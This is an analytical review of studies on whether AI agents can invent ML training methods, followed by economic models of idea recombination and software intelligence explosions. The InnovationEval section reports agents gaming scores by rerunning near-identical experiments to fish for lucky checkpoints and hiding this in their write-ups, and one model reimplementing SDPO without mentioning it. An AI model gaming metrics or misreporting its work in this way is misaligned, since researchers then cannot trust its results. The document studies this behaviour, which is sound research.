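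It is hard to tell whether an agent worked out a technique or remembered it. When METR started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements and then named some from later records. METR left those runs out of its estimates. Prime Intellect cut off internet access, but that doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

Prime Intellect had tested novelty more directly in the spring. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.7, on the same optimizer track. With access to other entrants' public submissions, both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. An important part of Opus's recipe was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human entrant had published. Opus found it only because a restart made it check for new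 submissions. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check that ruled out recombinations of public methods, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

This is the clearest evidence that the agents' gains came from known parts, although both models are now well behind the best. Fable 5 did far better in August, but Prime Intellect again found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. It couldn't tell whether this was because of the models or the contest. New ideas take more work for people too. By the language model's estimates for METR, human entrants put in about eight times as much work per 1 percent of improvement for an invented speedrun change as for an imported one. But the optimizer track still had room for improvement, since the human record fell from 2,990 steps in May to 2,600 by August.

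## AI agents asked to invent a method

An agent can beat a speedrun record by retuning a recipe that already works. Epoch AI set a harder task in InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarize in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Agents had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their improvement with the one human researchers had achieved in a recent paper.

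The comparison works only if the agents have had no access to the paper. Epoch AI chose one from January 2026 that was not in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and cut off the agents' internet access. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours for the whole project, which included generating ideas, implementing them and analysing the results.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human gain, but its method made training much slower. Counting only improvements that followed the rules, at similar training times, Sol achieved 15 percent, and it seems to have got even that by copying techniques it had already learned. According to Owen's longer report of the same name (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is practically no improvement.

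Both agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky ones. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out altogether. Both also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A person would therefore have to check every result, which reduces the benefit of automating the research.

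### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It addresses two weaknesses of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so if a program has one bad line, every line gets the same low score. GRPO also doesn't use the error message, which may show what went wrong.

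With SDPO, the model first answers a question x, and the environment returns feedback f, such as an error message or a failed test. The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback in its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how likely each token of the old answer seems now. The model with the feedback acts as the teacher, and the model without it as the student. The score of token t is

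A_t = log [π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where π is the probability the model assigns, y_t is the token and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 once the model has seen the feedback, its score is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes that token less likely. Tokens on which teacher and student agree score zero.

In one example, a model wrote a function that returned all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback said to leave out n. The teacher flagged only a few tokens, around the mistake, although it had not seen a correct answer. Training adjusts only the student. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that this keeps the teacher from drifting towards the student and ignoring the extra information.

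SDPO adds little computation because scoring existing text is much faster than generating it. On a set of programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8 percent accuracy with SDPO and 41.2 percent with an improved GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The gains varied by subject. After five hours of training, SDPO was far ahead on chemistry questions, but GRPO was about three points ahead on biology questions for both models that Hübotter and colleagues tested.

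### Is SDPO a recombination?

Most of SDPO's parts have clear precedents, and Hübotter and colleagues list many of them. In on-policy distillation, from 2024, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. SDPO keeps this token-by-token scoring but, like GRPO, learns from the environment's feedback instead of from a stronger model. Researchers already knew that a model can often correct its answer after reading feedback, and several earlier systems used this ability to generate revisions.

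The part of SDPO with the weakest precedent is its use of one model as both student and teacher to grade a finished attempt, but other groups reached similar methods at about the same time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), from February, also treats the model that has seen the feedback as a teacher and trains the model to do as well without it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) analyses SDPO and a method from the same year by Zhao and colleagues as two versions of one approach. Since several groups arrived at nearly the same method within months, the parts were probably available to all of them. SDPO therefore looks like a recombination with a modest new part, although almost any method does if it is divided into small enough parts.

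If so, InnovationEval is evidence that recombination can be hard to automate. The training data for Sol and Fable 5 almost certainly covered GRPO, distillation and self-correction, and both agents had plenty of compute to try combinations of them, but neither found a useful one.

Implementing SDPO was also difficult. While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. An agent that had thought of SDPO for itself might also have dropped it after a few bad runs, so the low scores of Sol and Fable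 5 reflect both missing ideas and poor execution.

SDPO is also only one method, and another paper's method might have been easier or harder to match. But the agents didn't have to find SDPO itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* proves that methods of this type can settle on behaviour worse than the best available, and proposes an alternative. There was room to match SDPO's gain in another way, but the agents didn't find one.

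### Two unpublished papers

InnovationEval gave agents a score to improve, but much research starts with a question that has no score, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such questions using "shadow evaluations". For each of two unpublished papers, the paper's authors wrote down its central research question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then worked on the question and wrote its own paper, which the same authors graded as conference reviewers.

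One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, separate GPU credits, and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators who answered a survey had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures:

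| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what makes publishable research | Both agents dismissed good hypotheses after weak tests on hand-picked or synthetic data |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | When AI reviewers criticized the experiments, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats |
| Poor backtracking | One agent abandoned six approaches in 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no approach would work |
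| Poor awareness of time and money | Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them |

The agents struggled mainly after their first hypotheses failed. Both sets of authors found those hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that its hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

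The agents also received criticism from an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. A reliable AI reviewer could in principle provide a training signal for better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

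Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. Sol used real data, which was an improvement, but spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best one at a larger scale. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly, whereas the same model hid its reruns in InnovationEval. Having a number to improve there may have encouraged it to hide them, though two cases are too few to tell.

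The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative claim. These problems probably didn't change the outcome, because the scores were so low and the AI reviewers found similar faults. Generalizing from two papers is a bigger problem, although *InnovatorBench* (2026) found impatience and poor use of resources in older models too, including GPT-5.

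It is less clear how much this matters for algorithmic progress. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, note that improvements in efficiency can be measured, and that agents are already useful for tasks with measurable results. They expect agents to speed up efficiency work, but doubt that this will lead to rapid progress across all of AI.

### Improving one component at a time

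Two papers and one training method are a small sample. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 140 tasks in 12 areas, including language models, robotics and optimization. Each task asks for a better version of one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective. The agent gets working code for at least three human-designed methods but can edit only that component. It can't change the test or make the model larger, and its method has to work in at least three settings.

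On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human method averages 42.6 across all areas rather than 50, because different methods can win on different measures within a task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models tested in full, scoring 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after up to three tests. An agent that resubmitted the best human method unchanged would have scored about 42.6, so the agents' new versions were usually worse than code they had already seen.

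Despite their low average, the agents matched or beat the best human methods in some areas. Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 in optimization and theory, where the best human methods scored 41.3. In language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the human score of 43.7. The agents did much worse in some other areas, such as causal reasoning and time series.

Lyu and colleagues also changed the instructions, asking for better engineering instead of a new method. Several models scored higher this way, by tuning settings and applying known techniques. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well under either instruction. The finding that models are better at tuning than at invention therefore applies mainly to the weaker models, and may not hold for stronger ones released since.

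Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly combined parts of the human methods they had been given and presented the result as new. New components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why these should help. As with SDPO, combining methods is much easier than producing a combination that beats them.

More attempts helped on the simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. An evolutionary search was scored on two of the three settings. Its results on those two held steady or improved, but its results on the hidden third setting got worse.

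Agents have done better at inventing training methods when they could check their progress quickly against a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, and benchmarks measured the result. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. The agents used Opus 4.8, the model that failed both shadow evaluations, so the kind of task probably explains the difference. But the comparison uses the agents' best methods, and eight hours is a short time for a person to develop one.

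### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

The strongest result in the agents' favour comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested the narrower skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem. The model being tested decides what to try, a separate coding agent runs the experiment and reports back, and the model decides what to do next. Because the coding agent is always the same, a model can't gain an advantage by writing better code.

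Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much experimental compute each model needed to match an expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. They recruited 24 experts, only about three per task, so a larger group might have set a higher standard. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only eight tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

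Choosing experiments well reduces the compute needed to find an idea that works. Suppose a fraction p of a researcher's ideas work and testing each one takes compute c. Finding one that works then takes c/p on average, or 500 GPU-hours if one idea in 50 works and each test takes 10 GPU-hours. A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient needs about 217. But if none of the ideas work, better experiments only show this sooner. To invent a method, the researcher has to come up with a new idea that does work.

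The two skills overlap. A model taking TasteVal has to think of things to try, so its score probably reflects some inventiveness. Inventing a method also requires good experiments, as Fable 5.1 showed when it gave up on SDPO. But some studies find a gap between the skills. *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm* compares the difference to choosing which mountain to climb versus how to climb it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals, and Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement, and other researchers agreed about 77 percent of the time.

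AI agents have quickly become better at choosing experiments. *MLS-Bench* includes a test in which agents divided a compute budget between small and large training runs on five language-model tasks. Four of the five models did worse when they chose the division than when they followed a fixed schedule of full-sized runs. Those models were a few generations older than Opus 5.5. In *TasteVal*, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores show no such acceleration. If scores, like loss, improve slowly as compute grows, a small improvement in score can count as a large gain in efficiency.

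This pace makes it hard to compare the studies. On the *TasteVal* trend, a model nine months older than Opus 5.5 would be only about 0.3 times as efficient as the best expert. The agents that failed to invent good methods used older models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the apparent gap between choosing experiments and inventing methods may come from comparing different generations of models. Fable 5 is also a doubtful test because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may have lowered its InnovationEval score, although it still led Prime Intellect's optimizer contest.

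Rerunning InnovationEval on the latest models wouldn't settle the question, since their training data probably covers SDPO. Epoch AI plans to repeat the evaluation, but each new generation of models will require a human method too recent to be in its training data.

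## Economic models of combining and searching for ideas

The agents that failed to invent a good training method probably knew most of the parts they needed. Their difficulty was finding a working combination before they ran out of time and compute. Economists have modelled this kind of problem since the 1990s to explain why economies keep growing. Their models express the recombination and search explanations mathematically, but give different predictions of how much a researcher would gain from ten times as many experiments.

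### More pairs than anyone can test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the hybrids a research station breeds by crossing plant varieties. N ideas can form N(N−1)/2 pairs. Each successful pair becomes a new idea that researchers can pair with others, so the number of possible pairs grows faster and faster.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1 percent of pairs are useful. Testing every pair adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which add another 61 ideas. Growth stays modest for several rounds, but there are over 1.6 million untested pairs in the sixth round and over 150 million in the seventh. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for about 21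 million tests a year, enough for the sixth round but not the seventh.

After that, extra possibilities don't affect growth, which depends on how much people spend on testing. Weitzman concludes that the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than the supply of potential ideas does. Growth is steady in the long run only if the useful share of pairs stays constant. Growth can stop if combining ideas keeps getting harder, or explode if combining them keeps getting easier.

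Machine-learning research can reach this limit in the first round. Testing 4,950 pairs of techniques takes 17 days on one chip with the five-minute runs that Karpathy's autoresearch uses. Testing the same pairs with runs as large as those behind ASI-Evolve's dataset takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as a very large training run.

### What more draws buy

Weitzman's model is mainly about how many useful ideas there are, but a researcher choosing an optimizer needs only the best one. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) describes a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum in which each research attempt is a random draw from a distribution of quality, and people use only the best draw so far. The value of more research then depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly very good results become rare.

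Take an exponential tail with mean 1, where the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). To find the expected best of n draws, imagine n light bulbs whose lifetimes follow this distribution. The best draw is the lifetime of the last bulb to fail. With n bulbs lit, the average wait for the first failure is 1/n. Bulbs with exponential lifetimes don't age, so the average wait for the next failure is 1/(n−1), and so on. Adding up the waits gives

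E[best of n] = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Making ten times as many draws therefore adds ln 10, or about 2.3, whether the researcher goes from 10 draws to 100 or from one million to ten million.

With a power-law tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−a), for x of at least 1. The best of n draws will be close to the level that one draw in n exceeds. Setting x^(−a) equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/a). Multiplying the number of draws therefore multiplies the best result instead of adding to it. If a is 2, ten times as many draws make the best result about 3.2 times as large.

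| Number of draws | Expected best, normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Power law (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,770 |

Jones proves that after K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K on average, whatever the distribution. We can therefore learn about the distribution's tail from the size of records, but not from how often they occur. On average, each record beats the last by the same amount if the tail is exponential, and by the same proportion if it follows a power law. If the distribution is normal, the margin shrinks.

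The shape of the tail also depends on what the researcher measures. By Kaplan's scaling law, reducing loss by 1 percent takes about 20 percent more compute. If reductions in loss have an exponential tail with a mean of 1 percent, compute-equivalent gains have a power-law tail with an exponent of about 5. Running ten times as many experiments then lowers the best loss by only another 2.3 percent but multiplies the best compute-equivalent gain by about 1.6.

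In Kortum's model, the growth rate of the best result is the growth rate of the number of draws divided by a. If the total number of experiments grew fivefold a year and a were 5, efficiency would improve by about 38 percent a year. That requires researchers to run more experiments every year, which more compute doesn't guarantee. If they need larger experiments to learn anything about larger models, they may run the same number each year. The eleventh year would then increase the total number of experiments by only a tenth and improve the best result by about 2 percent.

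The nanoGPT speedrun gives a rough check on the shape of the tail. From early 2025 to March 2026, each record improved on the previous one by an average of 1.3 percent. If the logarithms of the gains had an exponential tail with that mean, the chance of a record as large as Brunborg's sixfold speedup would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰. So either the tail is much thicker than that, or Brunborg was drawing from a different distribution than everyone else.

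The natural way to represent a new idea in these models is the second possibility, a change in the distribution rather than a lucky draw. But Brunborg's parts were old, so bringing in a neglected technique can also change the distribution. Kortum's framework allows the distribution to shift. Jones keeps it fixed, on the grounds that it covers every possible technology and that people have to discover some before others. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor.

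### Every combination as a draw

Jones joins the two models by treating each combination of parts as a draw. If researchers can include or leave out each of N parts, there are 2^N combinations. With the exponential tail above, the expected best is

ln(2^N) + 0.58 ≈ 0.69N + 0.58

Ten parts give 1,024 combinations with an expected best of about 7.5, and twenty parts give about a million with an expected best of about 14.4. Each new part doubles the number of combinations and adds about 0.69 to the expected best, so the expected best grows linearly with the number of parts even though very good draws are rare.

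If the number of parts grows exponentially, so does the best result. Jones can therefore explain steady economic growth without the power law that Kortum had to assume. This conclusion still depends on the tail of the distribution of results. With a normal distribution, the best result grows at half the rate of the number of parts. With the thicker-tailed lognormal distribution, its growth speeds up without limit. With the much thinner-tailed Gompertz distribution, it rises by only a constant amount each year.

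The two models also differ, in a way that data can test, on how many record-setting ideas steady economic growth requires. The flow of these ideas can be constant in Kortum's model, where each is a proportional improvement, but must grow in Jones's, where each improvement is proportionally smaller than the last. Kortum wanted to explain why US inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Changes in patent law explain some of this increase, but Jones also finds that patents grew between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes. The evidence favours a growing flow of ideas, though it doesn't show that the ideas were combinations.

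Until March 2026, the speedrun looked more like Jones's model. Entrants set about two records a month in 2024 and about four a month afterwards, while the average gain shrank. More entrants and a harder baseline could also have produced this pattern, which Brunborg's record then broke.

### When every test costs compute

Jones's calculation assumes that researchers learn the quality of every combination. With five-minute training runs on one chip, testing all 1,024 combinations of 10 parts takes about three and a half days, testing the million combinations of 20 parts takes ten years, and testing those of 30 parts would take about 10,000 years. Weitzman's limit therefore applies to a researcher who can run only 1,024 tests. Having 20 parts instead of 10 doesn't help, because the expected best of 1,024 random combinations is 7.5 in both cases.

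*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that steady growth in Jones's model would fail if every test used real resources. Spending on research can grow exponentially, but the number of combinations grows faster, so progress would slow. Jones replies that researchers may not need to spend time on most combinations. The economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most are like "chicken ice cream", and people can reject those at once. Chess grandmasters similarly find good moves without examining every line of play. Jones adds that research teams have been growing, perhaps because it takes more people to evaluate the best combinations.

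Bad combinations are harder to spot in machine learning. Most of the changes Karpathy's agent tried didn't help, though it had presumably chosen each one as worth trying.

Jones also assumes that the draws are independent, so two designs that share 19 of their 20 parts are no more alike in quality than two that share none. This makes search look harder than it usually is. If gains always multiplied, a researcher could test each part alone and keep the ones that helped. If pairs of parts could also help or hurt, but larger groups had no further effects, the researcher would only need to test the parts and the pairs. A computer could then calculate the best combination without more training runs.

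| How the parts interact | Tests for 10 parts | Tests for 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gains multiply | 11 | 21 |
| Pairs of parts interact | 56 | 211 |
| Every combination is an independent draw | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Each count includes one test of the baseline. Machine learning probably falls somewhere between the first and last rows. Gains often don't multiply, as the ablations of the modern transformer showed, but similar designs usually perform similarly, so few researchers would expect a transformer with a slightly different activation function to be a completely new draw.

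Related designs therefore offer fewer chances of a surprise than the same number of independent draws, but their similarity helps researchers use earlier results to predict later ones. Jones leaves correlated draws to future work and expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly as combinations become less alike. In *Recombinant Search*, Bardhi and Callander model researchers who use past results to predict how untried ideas will do. A good prediction about a novel idea generally requires taking every earlier result into account. Prediction is much simpler for derivative research, which stays close to earlier work, so even imaginative researchers have a reason to prefer small variations.

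Noise increases the amount of testing needed. None of these models includes it, but the same mathematics shows its effect. If a researcher trains 1,000 equally good recipes and the noise is normally distributed, the luckiest will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. If the speedrun's variation of about 0.0014 between identical runs is the standard deviation, the luckiest run would appear to lower the loss by 0.0045, equivalent to a compute gain of nearly 3 percent by Kaplan's law. That is twice the average real improvement from the later records. Researchers who run more searches therefore also need more repeat tests.

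### Predicting which combinations will work

A researcher can also run fewer tests by predicting which combinations are promising. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model how AI could help. In their model, a researcher has access to A^φ of the world's A ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5 and the stock grows from 10,000 ideas to a million, the number a researcher can use rises from 100 to 1,000, but the share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

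The ideas within reach form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations. The number of discoveries the researcher makes in each period is

b(Z^θ − 1)/θ

where b is a constant and θ measures how well the researcher can search a large space. If θ is 1, discoveries rise in proportion to the number of combinations. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes b ln Z, the same logarithm that governs the best of n draws from an exponential tail. Suppose a researcher goes from 10 accessible ideas to 20, which multiplies the number of combinations by 1,024. Discoveries rise about 1,000-fold if θ is 1, 33-fold if θ is 0.5 and only twofold if θ is close to zero.

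AI can raise φ by finding relevant papers and θ by predicting which combinations will work. Agrawal and colleagues give examples of both from drug research, including BenchSci, which finds useful compounds in the literature, and Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might make good drugs.

Language models' training data already covers most published machine-learning techniques, so better access to those techniques would probably help them less. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to match SDPO seems to reflect a low θ more than a low φ.

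The best-of-n formula gives a rough estimate of the value of better prediction. Suppose a model can discard 99 percent of candidates before testing without ever discarding the best ones. Each test then counts as 100 draws, which adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the expected best when the tail is exponential with mean 1. If Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage over experts in TasteVal means 2.3 times as many effective draws, it adds ln 2.3, or 0.83, about a third of what ten times the compute would add. With a power-law tail where a is 2, the same advantage makes the best result about 1.5 times as large. These figures are upper limits because a real predictor will sometimes discard the best candidate, and is most likely to do so when that candidate is unlike anything that worked before.

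N ideas can be combined in 2^N ways. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. The essay reports that Agrawal and colleagues doubt AI can overcome this growth in the long run, because every field will eventually have too many ideas for any machine to search all the combinations. In their model, progress then slows but never stops, and better access to existing knowledge keeps helping. Their argument applies to searching every combination, so if only pairs of ideas interact, the search is much smaller, at about 35,500 tests for 266 ideas.

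### How far apart to look

The models so far don't distinguish between combining two optimizers and combining an optimizer with something from biology. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a company chooses the distance d between the ideas it combines. The chance of success falls with distance as e^(−βd/λ), where β is a constant and λ is the power of AI in research. The payoff rises as d^η, where η is between 0 and 1. The company maximizes the product of the two. Setting the derivative of its logarithm, η/d − β/λ, to zero gives the best distance:

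d* = ηλ/β

The more powerful AI is, the further apart the ideas a company should try to combine. But in the version from March 2026, the power of AI depends on the share s of research tasks it performs:

λ = M s^κ (1−s)^(1−κ)

Here M grows with AI's productivity, and κ is the share at which λ peaks. If κ is 0.6, the best distance is 73 percent of its peak when AI does 90 percent of the tasks, 31 percent when AI does 99 percent, and zero when AI does all of them. Companies would then combine only practically identical ideas, and knowledge would stop growing.

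That conclusion follows from the formula, which multiplies the power of AI by a factor that is zero when no humans are involved. The paper justifies the factor by arguing that AI favours well-explored fields with plenty of data, and that companies using similar AI systems will get similar suggestions. The experiments with agents support the second concern to some extent, since nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's contest found the same ideas. But duplicated work wastes only some experiments, so it is a poor reason to expect the distance to fall to zero.

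A revised version from October 2026 drops this result, and the best distance now stays above zero even at full automation. In the main simulation, it peaks when AI does about 80 percent of the tasks and then falls because of competition. A breakthrough between distant ideas makes later innovations easier, so rivals replace the innovator sooner and a risky project has less time to pay off. The decline disappears in a simulation without this effect on later innovation.

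The revision also reverses the predicted effect on growth. In the March version, falling AI prices lead companies to combine closer ideas and slow the growth of knowledge. In the October version, companies still choose closer ideas, but knowledge grows faster because innovations arrive more often. The newer result shows that many small recombinations can outweigh a few bold ones, but a prediction that reversed within seven months is weak evidence about automated research.

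It is also unclear whether combining more distant ideas brings larger gains in machine learning, as the model assumes. The transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, combined techniques from its own field.

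## How fast automated research could go under each explanation

In Weitzman's and Kortum's models, people do the research. If AI systems do it instead, better software also increases the supply of research, because the same chips can run more copies of a more efficient model, or copies of a more capable one. Those copies can then improve the software further. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

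AI systems already do part of the work of developing AI. The share of research and development work they complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

### The feedback model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of hardware initially runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the slow case, and 1.5 times as many in the fast case.

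| Doubling | AI researchers | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fast case, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling of efficiency takes 75 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 2 months, all the doublings together take 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, and efficiency in the model then becomes infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, so some limit missing from the model must slow progress before then.

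The returns to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each new doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers share that work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. r is about 0.63 in the slow case and about 1.7 in the fast case. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes two months. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two main outcomes, "foom" for acceleration and "fizzle" for slowing down.

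The same model in continuous form shows how sensitive the pace is to r. Let S be software efficiency and R cumulative research effort, in units where S = R^r. With fixed hardware, research effort accumulates in proportion to S, which gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

The exponent is positive when r is above 1, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is 1.9, the growth rate increases tenfold once efficiency has improved about 130-fold. If r is 1.2, that takes a millionfold improvement, and the software may well reach some limit first.

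Progress that fizzles out can also be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency improves about 30-fold in under a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In one rough example from Eth and Davidson, algorithms of all kinds improved by a median of 28 percent a year on large problems, while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent. That gives an r of about 4.

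Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The newest figures are in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by Eth and Davidson | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
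| Epoch AI, reported by Eth and Davidson | Chess programs; linear programming; logic solvers | 0.8; 1.1; 3.5 | none given |
| Eth and Davidson | All AI software | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with hardware held constant | the same |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | 1.2–1.9 | extends below 1 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI researchers | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but hardly any of the evidence rules out values below 1. The inputs are also poor. Headcounts are a poor measure of researcher quality, and any error in the estimated rate of software progress leads directly to an error in r. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that the usual estimate of 3× a year is too low and that 10× would raise r several-fold. The usual formula gives only about a twofold increase, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. Correcting for the selection bias Whitfill describes could lower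 r by just as much.

If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, according to Chan and colleagues. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their model.

Tadepalli's paper drops the assumption that AI can already do all the research. It separates efficiency, meaning how much research a chip produces on tasks that AI can do, from capability, meaning the share of tasks that AI can do. The tasks complement one another, so the ones left to humans limit the whole. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research can rise to at most

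(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the humans would produce alone, even with unlimited AI labour. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent.

An explosion then needs both kinds of return to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. Efficiency is therefore the likelier obstacle, and its return is the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. An explosion happens in 49 percent of all simulations, but the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of those in the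 fastest fifth.

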